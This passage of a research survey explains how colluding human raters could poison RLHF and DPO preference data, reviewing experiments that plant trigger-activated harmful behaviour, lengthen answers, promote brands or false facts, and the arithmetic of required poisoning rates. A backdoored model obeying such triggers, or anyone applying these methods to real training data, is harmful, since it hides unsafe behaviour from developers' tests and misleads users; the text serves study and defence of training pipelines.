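Linear models were harder to attack than neural networks on the Amazon data. The attacker needed to flip 10% of labels for complete success against a linear model and 5% against a neural network, although the two were almost equally accurate on honest data. Kusaka and colleagues proved that extra features make an attack harder, but only when the features stay fixed. The neural network learned its own features from the altered labels, so a larger reward model isn't necessarily safer.

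### From the whole data set to a rater's own tasks

The shift is exactly constant only if the features stay fixed. If a developer trains the whole network, a flip still changes the gradient by a definite amount, which Yang and colleagues also derive. In a reward model, that amount is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores. The difference changes as the network learns, so it describes a flip's effect at one moment and doesn't predict where training will end. Even if a linear reward model ends up where the attacker wanted, its scores can change the answers people see only through another stage of training.

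Real raters also have far less access than these attackers. Someone who can see and change every label can do anything a group of raters can do by flipping its own labels. If ten flips are too few for that person, they are also too few for the group, so the lower bounds and certificates still apply to raters within the linear model. The successful attacks are harder for raters to reproduce, because they depend on picking the best comparisons from the entire data set.

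In the language-model case, Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 raters produced the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the safety data set, so four of them could alter nearly 6% of it. That is about 19 times the 0.3% that was enough in the experiment. But the experiment flipped 90 particular comparisons rather than a random sample. If 70 raters shared the 30,000 comparisons evenly and at random, four of them would see only about five of those 90. They could also flip well over a thousand other labels, but most of those would have little bearing on the target.

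Honest labels on similar comparisons would also counteract the flipped ones, though random assignment protects clear preferences much better than contested ones. If a developer sends many copies of one comparison to raters at random and fits a reward model to those labels alone, without a penalty, the model's predicted preference will match the share of labels each answer gets. If every honest rater prefers answer A, and a group with 20% of the labels always chooses B, the model still gives A an 80% chance of being preferred and scores it higher. But if honest raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, its share drops to 48% and B scores higher. A group with 5.7% of the labels, like the four raters in 70, could reverse only splits closer than about 53 to 47.

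Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and change only part of the data. Success fell fairly slowly as the visible part shrank, which suggests that a full view isn't essential. However, they ran this test only on the robots and Atari games, not on language, where the result with a full view was strongest. Even with a partial view, the attacker could study all the visible comparisons before choosing which to flip, whereas raters usually have to label each one as it comes. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies comparisons that arrive one at a time, but its attacker can intercept all of them, which no ordinary rater can.

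Raters can't calculate $g^\dagger$ either, because they know neither the features nor other people's labels. But they can read the answers and recognise which ones resemble the kind they want to promote. That may be enough for a crude attack, particularly on a narrow subject that only a few specialists rate. The bounds on flips apply only to a fixed set of comparisons, so they don't cover raters who write their own prompts.

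## How much of the manipulation reaches the trained model

False labels affect the answers users see only if their influence lasts through two rounds of training, first of the reward model and then of the language model. Wu and colleagues' language-model experiment stopped after the first round. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr followed an attack by a simulated rater through both.

### A rater with a secret trigger

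The rater wants to plant a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that only a secret trigger word sets off. The rater writes harmful prompts that end with the trigger and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better.

Collecting new ratings would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered existing ones. They took about 42,500 of Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, picked some at random, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, and tested each on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger.

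The 7B reward model trained on unaltered data gave the safer answer the higher score in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) cut this accuracy to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy stayed at about 74% on prompts without it, so a developer who ran the usual tests would have noticed nothing. The 13B model behaved similarly, with its accuracy on prompts with the trigger falling from 76% to 45%.

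A reward model that reversed all its normal judgements would score about 27%. At a manipulation rate of 0.5%, the 7B model's score had already fallen two thirds of the way to that level. At 5% it scored 28%, an almost complete reversal, which explains why doubling the rate to 10% had little further effect.

So few comparisons were enough because no honest rater had labelled a prompt containing the trigger. The attacker's comparisons made up only 0.5% of the data set, but they were the only ones from which the reward model could learn how to score responses to prompts with the trigger.

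The attacker didn't need to choose the conversations or the trigger carefully. Altering random conversations worked about as well as altering those with the biggest difference in harm, and six other triggers were about as effective as the first. This makes the attack more relevant to real raters than ones that depend on searching the whole data set.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train language models with PPO, the reinforcement learning method in the standard recipe. They gave each model 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger so that it couldn't affect the score, and used a reward model trained on clean data to score the answers for harm.

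The backdoor appeared in the language model only when at least 5% of the comparisons were altered, although 0.5% was enough to reverse the reward model's preference. At 4% the attack failed, even though the reward model preferred the harmful answer in about 70% of triggered pairs. At 10% the backdoor was stronger than at 5%. The 13B language model was no more resistant than the 7B one.

Once the backdoor took hold, the trigger also made the model give harmful answers on subjects that hadn't come up in training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same altered data didn't have this effect, so the researchers attribute the spread to reinforcement learning.

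Running PPO over the prompts twice brought the necessary rate down to 3%, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. Altering only the most harmful conversations about murder also lowered the rate to 3%, but that backdoor worked well only on murder and poorly on other harmful subjects.

Five percent of this data set is about 2,100 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr think that may be impractical for a real attacker, but it depends on the project. Two typical members of the small group that did most of Anthropic's rating could have supplied more than enough, whereas reaching five percent in a very large project with evenly shared work would take hundreds of raters.

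### Why policy training filters the attack

Accuracy shows only which of two answers gets the higher score. PPO also responds to the size of the gap, and weighs it against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training goal has a known solution, which the DPO method also relies on. If $y_h$ is a harmful answer, $y_s$ a safe one and $\Delta$ the harmful answer's lead in score, then the ideal trained model satisfies

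$$\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi(y_s\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries and $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward lead of 0.2 for harmful answers raises their share to about 7%, while a lead of 1 raises it above 99%. An accuracy test counts both leads as the same error. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's lead for harmful answers grew as they altered more comparisons, which fits this account.

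Real training also falls well short of the ideal, because PPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces. The rater's harmful answers are in the reward model's data, but during PPO the language model writes its own. If it answered each of 212 triggered prompts once and 1% of its answers were harmful, the run would yield about two harmful answers. At 5%, it would yield about 11. These rates are only illustrative, but the researchers also think that more triggered prompts help the model discover the rewarded behaviour.

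The number of triggered prompts the model sees can't fully explain how strong the backdoor is. Two passes at a rate of 3% exposed the model to about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This is probably because the reward model was less thoroughly reversed at 3%, where its accuracy was 38%, compared with 28% at 5%.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason. Honest raters often disagree, so RLHF has to work despite many contradictory labels, and that robustness may also protect it against false ones. But the reward model learned the reversal easily from 212 labels, so robustness to bad labels can't explain much of the tenfold gap between the two stages.

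### What the experiment takes for granted

Several conditions helped the attacker. The same rater wrote the prompt and chose the better answer. If a second person had chosen, prompts containing the trigger would usually have received honest labels. The developers also reused the raters' prompts for PPO, and nobody checked the labels. Harmful prompts wouldn't have attracted attention anyway, because raters on such a project are supposed to write them.

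The setup may also have limited the attacker. The answers came from Anthropic's older models, so the simulated rater couldn't adapt prompts to the model under attack or learn from its replies. A live project with several rounds of ratings would allow both, but it would also let honest raters mark down strange behaviour.

The models were also weak by current standards. In several published examples, the clean 7B model answered a harmful request with "Sorry, what?", and the models with 10% altered data replied with only an ellipsis when the request lacked the trigger. The average score on ordinary prompts held up, but real users would have noticed that something was wrong with both the clean and the backdoored models.

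### Changing the style with labels alone

Many raters can't write prompts, and a trigger is of little use to an attacker who wants to change the answers all users get. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who controls only labels and wants the chatbot to give longer answers, which cost more to produce. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public safety data set, trained a reward model on the result and used it to train Meta's original 7B Llama model with PPO.

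The average answer grew 36%, from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). In a direct comparison, the altered model gave the longer answer to 73% of prompts. Its answers were harmful 9.9% of the time, up from 7.4%, but the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point.

To get this result, the attacker searched all the comparisons for those with the largest difference in length, while avoiding the flips that would damage safety most. No rater could do that, but the researchers also tried a cruder attack that flipped randomly chosen comparisons in which the longer answer had lost. Any rater can see which answer is longer. This attack raised the average length to 74 tokens, about half the increase of the first attack, and the altered model gave the longer answer to 57% of prompts. The attack was also easier to notice, because the share of harmful answers almost doubled to 13.7%.

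After Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the share of the model's answers containing them rose from under 2% to 76%.

A preference for length or punctuation probably passes through PPO more easily than one for harmful advice because a chatbot's answers already vary in length and punctuation, so the reward model always has some longer answers to reward. A trigger made from ordinary language also worked, but less selectively. When the attacker flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How", the model gave longer answers to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others.

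### Planting a name or an opinion

A company might pay a group of raters to make a chatbot praise its products. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this goal with a stronger attacker than such raters, one who can add whole comparisons to a data set, including the answers. They tried to make a model mention each of six subjects, among them Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, favourably or unfavourably. Testing both directions on both data sets made 24 cases. The added comparisons made up 1% of the larger data set and just under 5% of the smaller one.

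The experiments used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers. An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attackers wanted were increasing and had reached at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. In ten of the 12 cases where the attackers wanted favourable mentions, these reached 95% of answers or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

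People would soon notice the manipulation if a chatbot mentioned Coca-Cola in nearly every answer. A commercial attacker would want it to mention the name only where it fits, and the researchers left that kind of selective manipulation for later work.

The attack succeeded whenever the model mentioned the subject in the wanted tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before best-of-N training. It succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answers to the originals at least 82.8% of the time, with one exception at 71.4%. These are patterns across 24 cases, not tested thresholds, but they match the two obstacles in PPO: the model has to produce the behaviour sometimes, and the reward model has to prefer it strongly.

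Baumgärtner and colleagues also put planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model could start learning from them before the reward model was used. Raters who only compare answers couldn't do this, but those who write example answers for fine-tuning could.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to run similar attacks on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one attack they altered 3% of comparisons by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewriting the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. With the trigger present, mentions rose by an average of 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model and by less than one point in the least vulnerable.

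Model size didn't predict how susceptible a model was. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest. In Llama 2, it was 67 points for the 7B model but only 12 for the 13B. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same family.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, their equation is

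$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate, so 0.01 means 1%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The researchers conclude that even a little altered data can change a model dramatically. Their equation suggests something more gradual at first. It puts Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no altered data, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 1.1% at 2% and 4.5% at 3%. A small group would achieve little until it controlled a few percent, and after that each additional member would matter much more.

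The equation is only a rough guide. For the 14B model in the older Qwen 1.5 series, it gives 6.5% at a rate of 3%, but the main experiment measured a rise of 65 points at that rate. At a rate of 5%, the equation gives 140%, which is impossible.

### DPO removes one of the obstacles

DPO raises the probability of the recorded winner relative to the loser, even if the model would never have written the winner on its own. Training can therefore reinforce a harmful answer marked as better without the model having to generate it first.

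In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the trigger attack with DPO, using the same Anthropic comparisons and three 7B models. They report that the attack worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, compared with 4% to 5% when they chose the comparisons at random. The 0.5% figure, which has made DPO look much more fragile than PPO, depends on two conditions.

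The attacker chooses which comparisons to manipulate by first training a model on the entire clean data set and using it to find the most influential ones. Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models, which shared only 22% of their top choices. Raters have neither the full data set nor the model, so the result for randomly chosen comparisons is closer to what they could achieve.

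The other condition is repeated training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. When 0.5% of comparisons were manipulated, chosen for their influence, the average rating was 2.1 after two passes over the data and 3.4 after five. When the comparisons were chosen at random, 4% had to be manipulated to reach 3.4 after five passes. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model also made the attack more effective, which is consistent with the formula for the ideal model.

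Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make the model harmful without a trigger. Altering 25% of the comparisons, selected for their influence, had about the same effect as altering 50% at random. Without a trigger, the false labels have to outweigh the honest ones, so a colluding group would need to label a large share of the project's comparisons.

A simpler version of the attack in *PoisonBench* comes close to what a rater who writes prompts could do. Fu and colleagues added a trigger to 5% of prompts and swapped the labels so that the preferred answer was the worse one in a chosen respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. With the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12. It therefore appears harder for a group of raters to make a chatbot dishonest than to make it unhelpful, although the swapped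 answers may simply have differed less visibly in honesty.

Triggers don't have to be fixed words. In one of their tests, the attacker's comparisons gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, while the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. The models then also behaved badly for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a DPO backdoor that responds to an angry tone, including angry phrases that weren't in the training data.

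### Votes from ordinary users

People who rate answers inside a chatbot can write any prompt but can't write the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user whose prompts sometimes get the model to make a false statement, and who gives it a thumbs-up when it does. They trained a 7B model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, using a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers.

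A model can evidently learn to prefer a false claim without repeating it in its own answers. In one test, the attacker tried to convince the model that an invented animal was real. When offered a true and a false statement, the model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. When it was asked what the animal was, the false claim didn't appear until the attacker had supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, and then it appeared in 16% of answers.

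The attack was more effective at promoting insecure code than false facts. With the original 200 votes, the model wrote code with the attacker's chosen security flaw in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to promote something the model already knows how to do than to overwrite a fact. That would also explain why Wang and colleagues' labels changed length and punctuation so easily. When Hillel and colleagues switched to standard DPO, false claims about the invented animal appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

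### Poison in more than one stage

Most of these experiments cover only preference training. Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who also tampers with the supervised fine-tuning that comes before it. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests. In some of these, the attacker added a trigger phrase and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The researchers then ran DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, after adding the trigger to a random selection of them and swapping their labels. They used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of up to 8B, and judged by hand whether the model had complied.

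Changing 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the fine-tuned model obey more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean DPO or clean PPO afterwards cut that rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would think the problem was gone.

In the DPO tests on the smallest Qwen model, changing 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons made the attack succeed every time. Changing only comparisons succeeded 93% of the time at 1.5% and every time at 2%. Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack and the 1.5% comparison-only attack as two ways to use the same 1.5% budget, but the percentages refer to different data sets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples. If the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons, the combined attack altered about 450 items and the 1.5% comparison-only attack altered about 640.

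PPO was much harder to attack. Altering 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and altering refusals in the fine-tuning data had no effect after PPO with a clean reward model. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but had no effect on the 1.7B model. The altered fine-tuning examples trained the larger models to write harmful answers when the trigger appeared, and the altered reward model then kept PPO from removing that behavior.

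The changes to the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data have to match. When separate attackers used different triggers, altering 1% of refusals and 3% of the reward model's comparisons, neither trigger had much effect after PPO. A round of clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO also suppressed a backdoor planted in fine-tuning enough that the altered reward model couldn't restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO lasted into PPO when the reward model was also altered.

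In the 2023 experiment, Rando and Tramèr included their altered data in supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, so their model had already been trained to give harmful answers to the trigger before PPO began. They say the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect in that situation at the same 5% rate, though with different models and a different trigger. When the developer uses PPO, raters who can alter only comparisons may therefore need to alter more than 5% of them. No one has yet tested the two set-ups side by side.

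If some colluding raters wrote example answers for fine-tuning and others compared answers for the reward model, the group could attack both stages with the same trigger.

### Results by what the attacker controls

The table starts with the attackers who have the least control.

| Study | Attacker controls | Training method | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Labels | PPO | 5% | Answers 36% longer, or 16% with a crude choice of flips |
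| Hillel and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts and votes | Learning from single votes | 10% | Insecure code in 60% of answers, but no invented facts in open-ended answers |
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Prompts and labels, also used in fine-tuning | PPO | 5%, or 3% in two variants | Trigger unlocks harmful answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts and labels | DPO | 4–5% at random, 0.5% if chosen for influence | Trigger unlocks harmful answers |
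| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | Prompts and labels | DPO | 5% | Trigger lowers helpfulness by 21–58 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Prompts and labels | DPO | 2% | Trigger works every time on a 1.7B model |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Prompts and labels | PPO | 5% | Almost no effect |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | Prompts and preferred answers | DPO | 3% | Trigger raises mentions of a name by 1–82 points |
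| Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024 | Whole comparisons and some fine-tuning answers | Best-of-N | 1–5% | Wanted opinion spreads in 18 of 24 cases |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Prompts and labels, plus answers in fine-tuning | PPO | 5% of comparisons and 2% of refusals | Trigger works on the larger models |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own goal and test of success. The rate an attack needs depends on whether the model already shows the behaviour, whether a reward model stands between the manipulated data and the trained model, and whether the attacker can also alter the fine-tuning data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it gives 5% as the minimum for a successful attack on RLHF, and it leaves the reason for RLHF's robustness to future research. Researchers disagree about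 whether the attacker's share of the data or the number of altered items matters more.

Among the successful attacks that used a separate reward model, only the one by Wang and colleagues left the fine-tuning data clean, and it changed the model's style rather than its safety. Raters who could only label would therefore have a better chance of making a chatbot wordier or more excitable than of removing its safeguards. They could do more to a model trained with DPO, especially if they could also write prompts.

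All of these attackers were simulated, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The tests by Fu and colleagues give no reason to expect larger models to be safer, but nobody has published an attack of this kind on a leading commercial model. Clean preference training can suppress a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but these experiments don't test whether a later round of honest comparisons would remove one that raters had planted.

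## Why a coordinated group does more than scattered bad raters

In all of these experiments, a single attacker chose every false label, so they all served one goal. Ordinary data sets contain thousands of wrong labels from tired or careless raters, and reward models usually cope with them. The main difference is that the effects of these ordinary errors cancel out, while the effects of the attacker's labels add up.

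### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a reward model is learning how much to value brand names, and honest raters have no consistent view on this. Raters then mislabel 400 comparisons, and each wrong label pushes the weight on brand names up or down by one unit.

If the raters make these errors independently, and up and down are equally likely, most of the pushes cancel. Each push has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent pushes add, so the total of 400 pushes has a standard deviation of √400, or 20. The total will be within 20 units of zero about two times in three. If a colluding group produces the 400 labels and pushes the same way every time, the total is 400.

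In general, $N$ scattered errors add up to about $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ coordinated errors add up to $N$. Coordination therefore doubles the effect of four labels but multiplies the effect of 10,000 labels by 100.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, equal in size and unbiased, but errors from real carelessness often aren't. Raters who skim may tend to pick the longer answer. If 60% of the 400 errors favour length, the net push toward longer answers is 240 − 160 = 80 units, four times the typical total for unbiased errors. Raters who share a habit can therefore skew the total a little like a coordinated group does, even if they never communicate.

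When most honest raters agree, random errors don't cancel out, because each flipped label counts against the majority. They can weaken the majority's preference but not reverse it, as a coordinated group can. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If people clicking at random supply 40% of the labels, A's share drops to 68%, and the reward model still scores A higher. More random clicking would move A's share closer to 50%, but never below it. If a group supplying 40% of the labels always picks B instead, A's share drops to 48% and the reward model scores B higher.

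Careless raters also spread their errors across every subject they rate, while a coordinated group can limit its false labels to a single subject, such as one company or one war.

### Success as a function of the group's share

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much a group of a given size can achieve. Its examples are workers and consumers who alter their own data to get better treatment from a platform. The researchers don't consider this an attack, but their mathematics also applies to hostile groups.

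Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data and $P_0$ the distribution of everyone's unaltered data. The members agree on a signal, such as an unusual character, which they add to their examples along with a chosen label $y^*$. Write $g(x)$ for example $x$ with the signal added, and $f$ for the classifier that the platform trains. The group's success is the probability that an ordinary example gets the chosen label once it carries the signal:

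$$S(\alpha)=\Pr_{x\sim P_0}\big[f(g(x))=y^*\big].$$

The smallest share that achieves a given level of success is called the critical mass. For a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible, the researchers prove that

$$S(\alpha)\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. On those examples, $\Delta$ is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and the group's label. In 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected how their results depend on the classifier's error, but that error is zero here.

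If one ordinary example in 1,000 contains the signal and $\Delta$ is 0.5, a group with 0.5% of the data is guaranteed 90% success. If one in ten contains it, the group needs 33% of the data for the same guarantee.

A reward model can be treated as a classifier that predicts which of two answers wins. $\Delta$ is the honest raters' margin against the group's choice, so it is 0.2 if they split 60 to 40 and 0.8 if they split 90 to 10. Contested questions are therefore easier to influence. Raters who write prompts can pick a trigger that nobody else uses, which makes $\xi$ zero. Raters who only label have to rely on something already in the data, such as a brand name, which honest raters will also have labelled.

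Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with IT skills. For almost perfect success, the group needed to alter fewer than 100 résumés when members could change both the text and the label, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. Where they placed the signal hardly mattered, provided the signal was unique.

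Randomising some of the other labels lowered the number a group needed, because the honest data then counteracted the group's data less. Preference data may be vulnerable for the same reason, since honest raters often disagree.

The researchers argue that individuals can do little alone, because each supplies a tiny part of a large platform's data. That is true of a rater on a project with 10,000 people, but it was much less true of Anthropic's 2022 project, where about 20 people did most of the rating.

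### Mistakes and rival groups

Hardt and colleagues assume that every member follows the plan perfectly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who make mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words and attach a chosen label, but some used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some tests, these members also attached a random label.

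When the mistakes affected both text and label, the success rate of a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% of the data and a 40% error rate.

In a training set of 20,000 résumés, the smaller group altered about 50 and got 45 right, while the larger group altered about 100 and got 60 right. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, so its mistakes must have done harm. Karan and colleagues explain this with an extra term in the bound, which grows when faulty examples resemble the signal but carry a different label. Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage.

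Consistency matters more for comparisons, because they have only two possible labels and each label that breaks the group's rule cancels one that follows it. If a small colluding group followed its rule on 45 labels and broke it on 5, it would have a net 40 labels in its favour. A larger group that followed the rule on 60 and broke it on 40 would have a net 20. Recruiting more people therefore helps only if they apply the rule reliably, which would be easier with a simple rule, such as always preferring the answer that praises a certain company, than with a subtle one.

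Several groups may also be working on the same data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan et al., 2025), a second group could reduce the first one's effectiveness by up to 75%, even unintentionally. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner et al., 2025) later provided the first theory of such cases. Its bound includes a penalty that grows when other groups use the same signal for a different label.

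*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to finite data sets. If four groups each have 1% of the data and all attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 4%. If their signals are unrelated, each group has only its own 1%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they can completely eliminate each other's guarantees.

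The researchers compared their guarantees with the results of classifiers trained on data that two groups had altered. Gradient-boosted trees met or exceeded the guarantee in all 60 set-ups and logistic regression in 58, but in 17 of the 60 the guarantee was too weak to be informative.

Raters with the same political views could therefore combine their influence without knowing each other, as long as they react to the same thing in the same way. Raters on opposite sides of a conflict might cancel each other out, but a developer can't rely on the two sides being equally large or careful. The training method also affects what a group can do. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies how differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual data on a model, can make collective action harder.

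### The case for number

If ten raters record 50 false labels each, their 500 false labels make up 5% of a data set of 10,000 comparisons. If the data set grows to 100,000 comparisons, the same 500 labels make up only 0.5%. Researchers disagree about whether such a group has then lost most of its influence or hardly any.

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For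 the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. If preference training works the same way, a larger data set barely weakens the ten raters' attack.

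These results may not apply to raters who only compare answers, because the attackers wrote whole documents or answers. The fine-tuning test also added only ordinary instructions to the clean data, and these don't conflict with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues always used as many examples of the model refusing harmful requests as poisoned examples, and adding far more refusals might have changed the result.

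Hillel and colleagues tested dilution with users' votes, which are closer to raters' labels. They tried to plant false financial news in a model, then had it choose between a true and a false statement. Before the attack, it chose the false one 34% of the time. With 200 malicious votes in a data set of 2,000, this rose to about 81%. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 clean ones, it was still 73%, so most of the effect remained although the attacker's share was about a tenth of what it had been.

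Hillel and colleagues explain that each malicious vote pushes the model in the same direction, while the clean votes concern other matters and push in largely unrelated directions, so they don't cancel the attack. To change one narrow belief, 500 votes might therefore be plenty in either data set. However, they ran this dilution test with a method that learns from votes on single answers, not with DPO, which produced much weaker effects when they tried to plant an invented fact.

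### The case for share

The same study's results were less alarming when the model had to write its own answers. Hillel and colleagues tested data sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 votes, with the attacker supplying 10%, 30% or 40% of the votes. The model repeated neither the invented facts nor the false news in any of these combinations, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 votes were malicious.

The researchers attribute the failures to too few malicious votes. But the successful run, with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, raised both their number and their share, so it doesn't show which one made the difference. Whether the number or the share matters, ten people with 500 votes would fail to plant such a claim. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold for PPO is ambiguous in the same way, because they altered different shares of a data set of fixed size, so the number of altered examples rose with the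 share.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the question mathematically. Their attacker adds invented comparisons to an honest data set to force the trained model close to a chosen target. For a linear reward model and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, they prove that the attacker can succeed with

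$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\big|\omega^\dagger\cdot\nabla L(\omega^\dagger)\big|}{0.278}\right\rceil$$

copies of one well-designed comparison. Here $\omega^\dagger$ is the set of weights the attacker wants, and $\nabla L(\omega^\dagger)$ is the gradient of the honest loss at those weights, like $g^\dagger$ in Yang and colleagues' bound. It grows with the honest data, so if the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, the ten raters would need about 5,000 false labels to keep up.

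The formula alone is weak evidence that success depends on the attackers' share of the data, because it gives a number that is enough, and a cleverer attack might need fewer. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO, but it shrinks as the honest data set grows, and they acknowledge that it falls below zero for large data sets, which makes it meaningless there. Yang and colleagues' minimum number of flips is better evidence because it rises in proportion to the honest data.

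*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also offers some experimental support. The post fine-tuned models on examples meant to give them a hidden enthusiasm for a chosen subject. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. The post concludes that its attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. That is plausible, but the effect may also have levelled off before 2,000 poisoned examples, in which case doubling the number couldn't have increased it.

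### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where extra clean data makes an attack stronger. Both sides of this dispute assume that it either weakens the attack or leaves it unchanged.

In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, and it still answered everyone in English. But they also tried mixing in 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, which reduced the poisoned share from 100% to just under 5%. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

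The clean lists apparently taught the model what was special about the poisoned ones. When every example contains both a number task and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples that have the task but not the name settle the matter. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

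$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to make the model associate the behaviour with the task or with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. With unlimited clean data of this kind, the last term vanishes and only the number of poisoned examples matters.

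The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the prompts, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. It also required at least about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. When poisoned examples made up a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened the attack again.

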